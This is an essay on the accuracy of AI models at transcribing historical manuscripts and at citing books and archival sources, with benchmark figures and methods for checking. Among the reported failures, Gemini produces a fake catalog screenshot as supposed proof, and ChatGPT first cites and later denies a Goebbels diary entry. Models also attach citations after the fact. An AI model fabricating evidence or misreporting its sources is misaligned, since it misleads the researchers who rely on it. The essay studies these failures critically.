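The strict columns are safer to compare across years because the modified rule changed, and they show a very large improvement. In 2024 the team got the strict WER down to 9% only by having Claude Sonnet 3.5 correct a Transkribus draft against the image. Opus 4.5 reached the same level on its own, and Gemini 3 Pro halved it.

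Gemini's figures are a little less secure than two decimal places suggest, because Humphries and Leddy report the settings that worked best on these pages. This usually makes a model look slightly better than it would with settings chosen beforehand, but it could not explain the wide gap between Gemini and the other models.

### Models released in 2026

For newer models, the broadest set of results comes from the University of Basel's Research and Infrastructure Support unit (RISE). *The RISE Humanities Data Benchmark* (Hindermann, Marti and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of small datasets with manually verified answers. A program submits the datasets to many models and scores the results automatically. By late November 2026 the collection had 13 tasks.

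The purest transcription task is RISE's *Medieval Manuscripts*, which uses 12 pages of a 15th-century pilgrimage account in late medieval German. A model has to keep the original spelling and abbreviations and return the folio number, the main text and any marginal notes separately. As of November 20, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon shared the best CER, 8.8%, and the median was 29.6%. The score ignores capitalization and line breaks, so it is more lenient than Humphries's strict rate in those respects.

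These numbers are much worse than Gemini 3 Pro's 1.67%, partly because the script is much harder and partly because RISE gives each field on a page equal weight, whatever its length. Suppose a model makes 25 errors in a main text of 500 characters and misreads both digits of the folio number. Pooling all the characters gives a CER of 27/502, or 5.4%. RISE averages 5% for the text with 100% for the folio number and gets 52.5%. Both methods are legitimate, but their results aren't comparable.

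A model can also score badly because it never delivered an answer. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, shares last place on this task. According to RISE's release notes, all of its answers were empty or cut off because its thinking had used up the permitted output. That is a problem for anyone using the model with those settings, but the score doesn't show whether Neon can read medieval German.

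Twelve pages are also too few to separate the good models. RISE gives models the same rank when the difference between them is within sampling error, and 29 current models share first place, including GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5, which is a year older. The images and answers have been public since October 2025, so some of the newer models may have trained on them.

A small model can be enough for easier material. RISE's Fraktur Adverts task uses classified advertisements printed in Gothic type in an 18th-century Basel newspaper. GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.8 out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 at about 60 times the cost.

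Specialist software has improved too. *Introducing Text Titan II* (Prokop, 2026) announced a Transkribus model with a CER that, by the company's own figure, is about 47% lower on average than its predecessor's. If the gain carried over to the 50 English pages, a CER of 8.0% would fall to about 4.2%, close to Opus 4.5's, so the 2024 comparison is no longer a fair test of Transkribus.

Some handwriting is still hard for models to transcribe. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) found no existing model useful on medieval English court rolls in Latin. A model trained for the purpose reached a word error rate of 21%. Gemini 3 Pro's corrections lowered the rate to 12%, which the researchers considered accurate enough to save paleographers a good deal of time.

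### What people achieve

Humphries says Gemini 3 Pro performs comparably to expert human typists. The human figures used in this comparison come from people doing quite different jobs.

The most favorable human error rates come from studies of typing. In a study from the 1980s, novice typists had an average CER of 3.2%. Experienced professionals did much better, with an average of 0.95% and a range from 0.4% to 1.9%. In a 2022 study of 1,301 university students, error rates were between 12% and 21%. Participants in both studies were copying typed text, so Humphries reasonably treats their rates as a floor, since handwriting is harder to copy.

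Studies of harder material give much higher error rates. The 2024 paper cites rates of around 10% for staff transcribing medical records. It reports only one study of people transcribing historical manuscripts. That study, by Oliveira in 2018, used early modern Italian documents in an uncommon script, and the WER was as high as 35% to 43%. None of these people transcribed the 50 fur-trade pages, so we don't know how a trained historian would score on them.

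The other benchmark is the accuracy that commercial transcription services promise, which Humphries reports in two ways. The 2024 paper gives it as 99% accuracy, meaning one wrong word in 100, or a WER of 1%. A 2026 post, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, gives it as a CER of 1%. On the 50 pages, Gemini's strict WER is about 2.6 times its CER. At that ratio, a CER of 1% allows about five wrong words on a 200-word page, compared with two for a WER of 1%.

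Whether Gemini 3 Pro passes depends on this choice. Its modified CER of 0.69% meets the looser promise, but its modified WER of 1.33% misses the tighter one, and its strict rates miss both. The promise covers only clear images and legible writing, and the services may not deliver the accuracy they advertise.

### Using disagreement between models

The 2026 post is mainly about finding the errors that Gemini 3 Pro still makes. In 2024 the team had reduced errors by having one model correct another's work. That stopped working with newer models, which introduced about as many errors as they fixed. So Humphries used the other models only to flag suspicious words and left the decision to a person.

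He compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcription of the 50 documents with transcriptions by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Wherever either differed from Gemini 3 Pro's, the program flagged the spot for someone to check against the image. Excluding capitalization and punctuation, the original transcription had 139 errors in 10,060 words. (The post gives the rate as 4–5 errors a page in one place and about 3 in another. Over 50 pages, 139 errors is 2.8 a page.) The program flagged 374 spots, and 106 of them were real errors.

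If each flag is treated as one word, the results look like this:

| | Gemini 3 Pro wrong | Gemini 3 Pro right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 106 | 268 | 374 |
| Not flagged | 33 | 9,653 | 9,686 |
| Total | 139 | 9,921 | 10,060 |

The check caught 106 of 139 errors, or 76%. Only 28% of the flags were correct, but false alarms matter little when a reviewer can dismiss each one in a few seconds. A flagged word was about 80 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, and the reviewer had to look at less than 4% of the text, so the check seems well worth the effort.

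After correction, the modified CER fell to 0.23% and the modified WER to 0.33%, which meet either version of the commercial promise. Humphries also writes that by the strictest standards the result was "equivalent to that of an expert human". The strict CER was 1.25%, though, which is within the range for experienced typists but above 1%.

In the 33 errors that went undetected, all three models gave the same wrong reading. This would almost never happen if their mistakes were unrelated. If the two checking models each misread 4% of words, both would misread a given word about 0.16% of the time. That would cover less than one of Gemini's 139 errors, and all three readings would still have to match. The models' errors are evidently correlated, probably because the models learned from much the same text. About a third of the shared errors were corrected spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer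 had written "Mooss". Another third involved page numbers and damaged words. The rest included three misread dates or numbers, five small deletions and two insertions.

Adding a fourth model would therefore help less than it might seem. Two of the three models come from Google, so a model from another company would be somewhat more independent. But if every model writes "Moose" because it is the more likely word, the transcriptions will still match and the error will go unflagged. A reviewer can find such errors only by checking some of the unflagged text against the page, and at the rate in the table would need to check about 300 words to find one.

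Humphries has an interest in the method's success because he has built it into ArchivePearl, a transcription tool he develops, which charges users enough to cover its costs. He discloses this in the post, and the counts are specific enough for others to try to reproduce. An outside team should repeat the check on different documents, preferably with reviewers who haven't seen the reference text.

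When only one model can read a script, a researcher can compare several of its transcriptions of the same page. Mattingly (2026), in *Where the Readings Disagree*, ran a small model five times on a page of a late-tenth-century Gospel book, with enough randomness for its readings to vary. The program selects the most typical of the five transcriptions and flags any word that fewer than half of the runs agree on. All five runs agreed on 71 of the page's 96 words, and 11 words fell below the threshold. The method can reveal where readings are uncertain, but it will not flag a mistake that the model makes in every run.

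### Errors that don't show in the average

Jesús Sanjurjo's project is using an AI model to transcribe the registers of the royal prison in colonial Havana, which fill 12 volumes and tens of thousands of pages. In *The Machine's Silences*, Sanjurjo (2026) reports that the model reads the notarial hand quickly and mostly accurately. Its characteristic error is omitting things, such as a marginal annotation, a second offense, or the short line recording that a prisoner died. Omissions are harder to catch than invented details, which a checker can look up on the original page, because nothing in the transcription prompts anyone to look for a missing line.

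Omissions barely raise the CER. If a register page has 3,000 characters and the model skips a 30-character note of a death, the CER rises by one percentage point, as much as it would for 30 misplaced commas. Cross-checking helps only if another model transcribes the missing line. Humphries found few deletions in his documents, but a reader of his 2025 post reported that Gemini could skip whole lines and was weak on marginal notes. Models also did worse on marginal notes in RISE's medieval pages, where the median CER across models was 19% for the main text and 37% for the first marginal note on a page. On the only page with three notes, the medians were 88% for the second note and 100% for the third.

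An average error rate can also obscure modernized spelling. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Levchenko tested 11 models on 1,030 pages of Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800, measuring both the CER and how often the models mishandled letters specific to the period. Gemini 2.0 had a lower CER than Claude 3.5 (6.1% against 6.8%), but its error rate on the historical letters was 32%, against Claude's 15%. A historian of spelling who chose between the two by CER would have picked the less suitable model.

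The letter ї was gradually giving way to і in these books. It appeared about eight times per document in the 1750s to 1770s, but no model preserved it more than 30% of the time, and most often they typed і instead. A linguist working from those transcriptions could easily conclude that printers had largely abandoned ї before 1750. Some models also made the opposite error, inserting letters that Peter the Great's reform had abolished by 1710. All of the models in Levchenko's study are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better, but "Mooss" suggests that the tendency persists.

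The same thing happens when a language model cleans up another system's output. In a test on German handwriting, *Efficient Domain Adaptation for Text Line Recognition via Decoupled Language Models* (2026) counted 168 corrections and only 14 new errors. But the correction model also changed the old spelling "frey" to "frei" and inserted "Zeit für mich" ("time for me") into a sentence about a funeral bell.

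Older software often made errors that a reader could see, such as "furr5". *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compares a specialized text-recognition system with a vision-language model, the kind that reads images and writes general text. The specialized system's errors stayed close to the shapes on the page, even when the result wasn't a word. When the text was unclear, the vision-language model tended to produce a plausible word. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026) gives an example from an edition of the letters of Presidents Taylor and Fillmore. In a sentence about presidential rejections of bills, Gemini 3 Pro turned "Vetos" into "Votes", an error that a spell-checker would not catch because "Votes" is a correctly spelled word.

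Names and numbers are especially easy to get wrong because context offers little help. A sentence may give no sign of whether the writer meant 1765 or 1766. Humphries attributes 6% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors to names and numbers. If that share applies to its roughly 440 strict word errors in the 50 documents, the model got about 27 names or numbers wrong, or one on every second page. In an older test that American University describes, two historians used a customized GPT-4o to transcribe a 1930s register of visitors to a plantation. It misread 12% of dates, 27% of names and 36% of locations, which make up nearly all of a visitors' register.

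Averages over languages are misleading too, since most of the strongest results are for English. *Mid-C20th Yiddish HTR* describes a trial of Gemini 3 Pro on a handwritten letter from the 1940s. On the first five lines, which contained greetings and remarks about the mail, the CER was between 0% and 17%. The next four lines described a locksmith's workshop, and the model began to guess. It replaced a locksmith's term with the greeting "Sholom Aleichem", the word for lathes with "receive", and a milling machine with a threshing machine. Telling the model that the text was about a workshop suppressed these errors, but a user who can't read the letter would have no way of knowing its subject.

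A reader of the cross-checking post had a related problem with Polish handwriting. No other model came close to Gemini, so the reader could only compare one Gemini model with another. This makes cross-checking weakest in the languages where models make the most mistakes. Another reader found that Gemini did very well on clear French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and thought that the difficulty of the handwriting mattered more than the language. The Yiddish letter suggests that vocabulary matters too, since the same writer's handwriting was readable until the subject changed.

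### Testing a model on a particular collection

Results depend heavily on the material, so a historian who wants to rely on a model should test it on the collection they are studying. Hindermann, Kasper and colleagues (2026), in *From Experiments to Epistemic Practice*, make such testing a main purpose of the RISE project. The test can be small, but it should reflect what the transcription is for, because errors that would invalidate a study of prices can be acceptable in a searchable index.

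The first step is to choose which pages to test. A random sample represents the collection as a whole, but it may contain hardly any of the pages most likely to cause trouble. It makes sense to divide the collection by handwriting, date and condition, draw some pages from each group, and include extra pages with marginal notes or tables if the research depends on them. Evaluators have to choose the pages before anyone sees the model's output.

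Next, two people should agree on rules for long s, abbreviations and damaged words, and then each transcribe the sample without looking at the model's draft or the other's work. This is called double-keying. A third person then resolves the differences and marks any places where no reading is certain, so that the model doesn't lose points for them. Comparing each typist's transcription with the final text also gives a human error rate for the same pages, which the published comparisons lack. Humphries and colleagues estimate that a student assistant transcribes five to seven pages a day, so double-keying 50 pages would take 14 to 20 person-days.

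The strict CER and WER are worth calculating for comparison with other tests. Sorting the errors by their consequences and calculating a separate rate for each kind, with its own denominator, is more informative for deciding whether to use the model.

| Kind of error | Example | Count it against |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a fact | 331 for 339, "Votes" for "Vetos" | All names, dates, amounts and key terms in the sample |
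| Changes evidence about language | "furs" for "furrs" | All nonstandard spellings |
| Leaves something out | A note of a prisoner's death | All entries, notes and insertions on the page |
| Rarely matters | A comma for a period | All punctuation marks, if at all |

If a model transcribes 300 out of 300 amounts correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. For 30 out of 30, the limit is about 10%. These limits are optimistic if all the amounts are in one clerk's handwriting.

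Finding omissions requires a separate pass that starts from the image. The checker lists every entry, marginal note and insertion on the page before opening the transcription, then looks for each one there. Proofreading in the usual direction, from the transcription to the image, mostly checks text the model included. In a register with numbered entries, counting the entries will reveal some omissions.

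The Havana project also stores what the model read and what it inferred in separate fields, with the evidence for each inference attached. Under that rule, the sugar-loaf entry would have "14 5" in one field and "14 lb 5 oz" in the other. The project records its confidence for each field and logs corrections instead of overwriting the earlier reading. A historian can then see whether a figure came from the page, the model's inference or a colleague's correction.

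## Checking citations to books and archives

A reader can check a transcription against the page it came from. A citation points to evidence somewhere else, and someone has to go and find it. Four things can go wrong:

- the source doesn't exist, which makes it a fabricated citation;
- the source exists, but its author, date, page or file number is wrong;
- the source exists but doesn't say what the model claims;
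- the source does say it, but the model left out other sources that point the other way.

Each check generally takes more work than the one before it. The estimates of work below are rough guesses for someone who can read the language of the source.

| Fault | Check | Cost per citation |
|---|---|---|
| No such source | Look up the identifier, the exact title and the author, or search the archive's catalog | Seconds for most articles, but perhaps two weeks if an archivist has to answer |
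| Wrong details | Compare every detail with the library or archive record | A minute or two once the record is open |
| Claim not supported | Read the cited passage and what surrounds it | Ten minutes for a page online, or a trip or copying order for an undigitized file |
| Contrary sources left out | Search independently for evidence against the claim | Hours or days of a specialist's time |

### Four answers about a children's book

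*Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom") is an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for the exact publication date, which affects how a historian relates the book to that year's events. ChatGPT named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author instead of Ernst Hiemer. After Waddington corrected it, ChatGPT cited a real entry about the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary. On another day, it denied that Goebbels had ever written about the book. In another session, it recommended a supposedly scholarly resource, but the link led to a neo-Nazi edition with a preface honoring Streicher as a martyr.

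None of these answers contains a fabricated citation, so a program that tests only whether sources exist would have passed the book, the diary and the link. The wrong author is an error of detail. The link works, but the model's description of it is false, and a user has to open the file to find out. The denial is harder to refute because it cites nothing, so a user has to search the diary. Asking a model again is a poor check, since here the denial was the later answer and it was the wrong one.

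Waddington caught all four errors because the material was familiar, and considers such failures "visible only to the people who least need the tool". That seems right for the denial, but it is too pessimistic about the wrong author, which someone who had never heard of the book could have corrected with a library catalog. These sessions also come from only one historian, so we can't use them to estimate how often such errors happen.

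### How often models invent sources

In 2023 Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026).

Those models were working from memory, and newer models without web access still often invent references. Naser collected 69,557 citations from ten models and used a program to look for them in three scholarly databases. The share with no confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a second check of 75 citations that the program had marked as fabricated found eight real ones. All ten models did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones. Most of the models were small and cheap,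 and the topics were all in science and engineering.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabrication rates between 10.2% and 98.4%. The five newest models, all from 2026, got every detail right in 31.8% of their responses and made up the reference in 35.3%. Two of the 26 models often declined to give a reference, which is the better answer when a model doesn't have one.

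Web search makes a large difference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the links that search-connected systems cited would open. It counted a failed link as invented if the Wayback Machine, which stores past versions of web pages, had no copy, so a real page that was never saved would also count as invented. Across ten systems from 2025 or earlier, 3% to 13% of links were counted as invented.

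Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models. The difference comes almost entirely from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the search models, so the data don't show that long research reports are inherently less reliable.

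Rao and colleagues also ran three search models on questions from 32 fields. In history, 8.3% of links failed to open, compared with 5.4% in business and 11.4% in theology. Within history, the rate was 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10.1% for GPT-5.1. Many of these dead links may point to pages that once existed, especially since the researchers took the links from data returned by the search tools. A 2024 Pew study found that a quarter of web pages from the previous decade had disappeared.

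Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave the three models a small program for testing links, the share of failed links dropped from 5–16% to under 1%. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits.

Some historians also see improvement. In *From enthusiasm to disappointment and back again*, the history institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences (IH PAN) calls hallucination less of an issue in 2026 than three years earlier. *Generative AI and History in 2025* describes how a historian of the American West tested ChatGPT's deep research mode. The 7,000-word report it produced had no fabricated citations, though the historian would have expected some in a similar essay a year before. This is encouraging, but it is only one report on a well-studied subject, based on published scholarship rather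 than archival files.

### Real parts in a false reference

Fabricated citations also get into print. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that estimated there were about 146,000 in preprints and journal articles from 2025. Such estimates are very sensitive to errors in the checking program, as İlter (2026) learned from experience in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*.

The first version of that study reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The program had extracted the references from PDFs, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the text that followed, and it had treated fragments of tables as references. İlter then checked the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first version had flagged.

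Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine details from real publications into one that doesn't exist. One gives the correct preprint number for the 2023 paper "Self-Refine", but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. Anyone who looks up the number will find a real paper and may well not check the other details. An automated comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine.

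Checking a citation requires comparing every detail with the record. For *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set of real and false references, people searched databases, publishers' sites and institutional repositories and compared the title, authors, venue, year and identifier. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that titles are usually the most accurate part of a model's reference. The DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for an article, is the least accurate, and volume and page numbers are often wrong too. A correct title is therefore weak evidence that the page number is right, and a historian needs the page number to find the passage. An entry in Google Scholar is not enough either, because hallucinated citations also appear there, as Information Today warns.

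### Why archival references are harder

A published article usually exists in many copies and appears in several databases, while an archival file may exist in a single copy, with a reference number that identifies it only within the archive that holds it, such as MH 106/2381/1 at the UK National Archives. No equivalent of the DOI covers all archives.

Catalogs are also incomplete. Many describe a box or a volume without listing each letter in it, and some descriptions are wrong. The catalog entry for the Albany ledger named the wrong merchant, so a search for the firm that kept it would have found nothing. If nobody has digitized a file, a researcher can't check it online. Archives also sometimes renumber collections, so a correct reference in a 1950 book may fail today unless the archive has kept a table of old and new numbers.

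The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a heavily used archive in Geneva, warns researchers in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalog numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives one example, the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository". The ICRC also points out that a reference may be missing for other reasons, such as an incomplete citation or a document held by another institution. It goes too far in stating that these tools can't indicate that no information exists, since DeepSeek indicated exactly that when Sand asked about the schoolgirl's diary.

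Other institutions describe the same requests. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, though only some of those contain invented sources. Sarah Falls, who manages the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that it is much harder for staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, told WCMU (2026) that she can't prove an article doesn't exist and can only say where she would expect to find a real one. *AI for Archival Research?* (McQuirter, 2026) reports that chatbots lead people to collections at the Hagley Library in Delaware that they might otherwise have missed. But the chatbots also offer items that don't exist and new acquisitions that the staff haven't processed yet.

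The National Archives' *Make a records enquiry* asks users to look up any AI-generated reference in the online catalog before sending an enquiry. Staff reply within 10 working days but won't examine records on a user's behalf.

Checkers also need to confirm that a real reference number belongs to the document cited. Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My 'methodology' was a series of errors* recounts how the family historian Lyn James checked three wills by men named Beaton that Gemini had listed. James found two in the National Archives' catalog. For the third, supposedly Francis Beaton's from 1652, Gemini gave four references in the series PROB 11/221. All four were real references to other men's wills, including Lazarus Swett's. When James asked for an image of the search result, Gemini produced a fake screenshot of the catalog with "Archives" misspelled.

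Gemini eventually wrote that the series contained no such will. It also wrote that it had no access to the catalog, so its denial is no more reliable than its four references. James's search is much better evidence, although a clerk might have spelled Beaton in a way the search missed.

An archival reference needs two searches, one for the number and one for the description, and both should lead to the same item. If they don't, the checker can look at published works that cite the same series to see what its references normally look like, and then ask the archive, mentioning that the reference came from a chatbot. The checker should record the result as found, not found or not checked. A closed or unprocessed file counts as not checked.

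None of the audits above measured how often models invent archival references. Low rates of invented references to articles and web pages may not hold for archives, because a search tool can't retrieve a file that has never been online.

### Does the source support the claim?

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical questions and then examined 4,649 of the models' citations to real papers. A model judge rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting part of it, and 15.9% as citing the wrong paper. A second model judge put the wrong-paper share at 10.6%. Either way, partial support was the most common outcome, and a check that only confirmed the papers existed would have passed all of these citations.

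Partial support should have its own category because a model can attach one citation to a sentence that makes several claims. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports, instructs its model judge to record partial support when a source supports only one component, and not to use other sources to fill the gap. Suppose a model cites a letter for the claim that a merchant left Albany because of debt. If the letter shows only that he left, the citation gives partial support, even if another document proves the debt.

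Someone has to read the source to make this judgment. *SurveyGraph* (2026) tried a shortcut on 160 sentences, comparing each with the title of a paper it cited and the title of one it did not cite. The cited title was closer in meaning in only 72 cases (45%), which is no better than chance.

Model judges that read the text do better, but they tend to be lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with the model 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher did not. *GANDR* (2026) tested a checker for legal answers against two people with legal training, who labeled 148 statements without seeing its verdicts. The checker caught 87.5% of the statements they questioned, and about 80% of its flags were justified, which is good enough for deciding what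 a person should read first.

All such tools depend on access to the cited source. According to Rao and colleagues, a test of citation checkers by Li and colleagues found nearly perfect accuracy when the source was open, but only 66% to 80% when it was behind a paywall. The tools cannot read a letter that has not been digitized.

Indirect citation is a milder version of the problem. The deep research report on the American West summarized an article by William Novak but cited a blog post, which excerpted another post summarizing a journal roundtable about the article. *Generative AI and History in 2025* still judges the report's summary remarkably accurate. But a reader who checks the cited post learns only that someone else described the article that way, so a careful checker would read Novak's article.

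### Sources left out

The last fault is omission, which checking the footnotes won't reveal. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management, and all four left out Indigenous practices, which mainstream scholarship covers extensively. A newer model did the same in March 2026. The models supplied the missing material when Waddington asked about the omission, so they evidently had it.

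Some omissions are predictable. Rao and colleagues summarize a study by Algaba and colleagues in which GPT-4o suggested references for 10,000 papers. About 90% of the suggested references that existed were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. A model that favors highly cited papers will tend to miss a dissenting article that few people cite, and probably most work in smaller languages.

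Comparing citations across models has the same bias toward famous works, because those are mostly the ones that several models know. Naser found that when three or more models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. But agreement would rarely confirm a reference to a single letter in a county archive, and it can't reveal a source that every model missed.

A better check is to have a specialist list the works and documents that any good answer must deal with, including the strongest evidence against the expected conclusion. The specialist should write the list before reading the model's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence it. Comparing the list with a second specialist's will show how much it depends on personal taste. The check is never complete, because the best counterevidence may be in a file that neither specialist has seen.

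### Citations in court

Lawyers have had the most public trouble with fabricated citations. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of later court decisions about AI-fabricated material.

| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 | Willison (2025) |
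| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) |
| October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill (2026) |

Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these cases involve people representing themselves. A British count by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 in October, including suspected cases. These figures are not error rates, because they include only the filings that someone noticed, and nobody knows how many others used AI without incident. The rise could reflect more use of AI, more vigilant judges or both.

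Charlotin codes fabricated authorities separately from real ones that a party misrepresented. One British immigration case from November 2025 involved one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones. A checker who looked up only the names would have caught the fabricated authority but missed the other four.

Specialist legal research tools retrieve real legal documents before answering, but Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that they still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These figures include wrong statements of law and real sources that don't support the answer, so they shouldn't be compared with the rates for invented links.

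Bad citations are easier to catch in court than in history because courts have public records to check against and opposing lawyers have every reason to look. A historian's reviewers have much less incentive to check. Rao and colleagues cite a survey of researchers in which 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

### How many citations to check

Most people can't check every citation in a long report, so they check a sample. Suppose a historian draws 60 citations at random from a very large set and finds no fabrications. If the true fabrication rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^60. That chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so at 95% confidence the fabrication rate could still be as high as about 5%.

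| True fabrication rate | Chance that 60 random citations include none |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

As with the transcribed amounts, bringing the limit down to 1% takes about 300 clean citations. These limits are one-sided; a two-sided 95% interval for 60 clean citations goes up to about 6%. The limit is only a little lower when the sample comes from a small set of citations. If 60 of a report's 300 citations are checked and all are clean, as many as 13 of the other 240 could still be fabricated.

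The calculation also assumes that the checker reached a verdict on all 60. If ten are archival files that nobody could consult, that leaves 50 clean citations and ten unknowns, and the limit for checkable citations rises to about 6%. Replacing the ten with easier ones would be a mistake, because a model may be most likely to go wrong on the files that are hardest to consult. It makes sense to sample archival references separately.

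Fabrications also cluster. In İlter's re-audit, two of the 50 papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications, and 46 contained none. An auditor who picked one paper at random and checked every reference would have found no fabrications 92% of the time. In the worst paper, which had seven fabrications among 336 references, a random sample of 60 would miss all seven about a quarter of the time. Checking a few citations from each of many reports is therefore a better way to judge a model than checking 60 from one.

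Each type of fault needs its own count. Confirming that 60 citations exist doesn't show how many support their claims, and a historian may have time to read only 20 of the sources. If all 20 support their claims, the upper limit on the share of citations that don't is about 14%.

### What a real citation leaves open

Even when a citation is real, accurate and relevant, the model may not have used the source to reach its answer. Rao and colleagues describe work by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized, meaning that the model answered from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. People do this too, and the document may still be good evidence, but the footnotes don't show that the model weighed the evidence before reaching its conclusion.

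A supported answer can also be wrong, since the source may be unreliable. Bohnet and colleagues, whose study Rao and colleagues also cite, found a correlation of only 0.45 between whether an answer was correct and whether its source supported it.

The larger problem is that each citation supports a single statement, and an argument also depends on how its statements fit together. Suppose a model writes that sugar prices ruined an Albany merchant. It cites a ledger for the prices, a newspaper for a shortage and a court file for the bankruptcy, and all three citations are accurate. The merchant may still have failed because a partner stole from him. A historian would want to know whether other merchants who paid the same prices stayed in business, which checking the three footnotes wouldn't show.

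## Testing conclusions against evidence the model has not seen

If sugar prices ruined the Albany merchant, other merchants who paid the same prices should have struggled too. A historian could write down that prediction before opening their account books. If the prediction held, the explanation would have better support, because the books could have shown it was wrong.

How strongly a successful prediction supports an explanation depends on how likely the result would be if the explanation were false. Suppose a historian thinks an attribution has a 50% chance of being right and expects an unread letter to mention a visit to Quebec. If the letter is 90% likely to mention the visit under the right attribution and 10% likely under a wrong one, finding the mention raises the chance that the attribution is right to 90%. But if many of the other candidates also went to Quebec, so that a mention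 is 60% likely under a wrong attribution, finding it raises the chance only to 60%.

Testing a model's conclusions against unseen evidence works best with documents that nobody has put online. A model can fit its explanation to documents it has already read, and its training data may include documents the tester thinks are new to it, a problem called contamination. Testers sometimes hide part of a known text instead, as Google DeepMind did with Latin inscriptions to test its model Aeneas, but a general-purpose chatbot may have seen the hidden words elsewhere.

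### The 1808 sketchbook

Yale's Beinecke Library bought the anonymous sketchbook from an antiquarian bookseller in 2020. Of its 84 pages, 34 have drawings or watercolors from a journey between Montreal and Fort William, a fur-trade post on Lake Superior. Most of the pictures have captions, but only three have dates. Humphries had spent many hours since 2022 trying to work out who made them, and he gave GPT-6.2 Astra the problem because he thought it was impossible to solve.

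Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes how the model reached its answer. The model began with the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader. On June 6, 1808, Frobisher noted that the Viscount of Chabot had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. Chabot was a French aristocrat who had served in the British Army and spent part of that year in Canada. The artist put the date June 8 on a drawing of Chaudière Falls, at present-day Ottawa.

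The model then found a footnote in historian Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral thesis that mentioned a diary of Chabot's journey. The diary was on microfilm in the Lafayette Collection, with copies at Cleveland State University. The model had not read it, but predicted that it would prove the attribution. The 22 minutes cover the work up to this point. Humphries still had to order copies and read them.

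The diary supported the prediction. Its dates and places matched the sketchbook's, and the handwriting looked like that of the captions. On June 18 Chabot recorded arriving at Fort St. Joseph, on Lake Huron, and wrote "I made a sketch", describing the same view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook.

These pieces of evidence differ in how well they separate Chabot from other people, especially anyone who traveled with him.

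| Evidence | Did the model have it when it named Chabot? | Would a companion on the trip fit too? |
|---|---|---|
| Frobisher's note of June 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Dates and places in Chabot's diary | No | Yes |
| "I made a sketch", with the same view of the fort | No | Only if the companion drew that view as well |
| Handwriting | No | No, if the match is right |

Frobisher's note is fairly weak evidence on its own. Thousands of people traveled this route in the early 19th century, and Humphries has said that the model's sources named hundreds of them. If a search covers 300 people and one in 100 would fit the sketchbook by chance, about three wrong candidates will fit. The diary is much stronger evidence because the model had already settled on Chabot before anyone opened it. A diary that put Chabot in Montreal on June 8 would have refuted the attribution.

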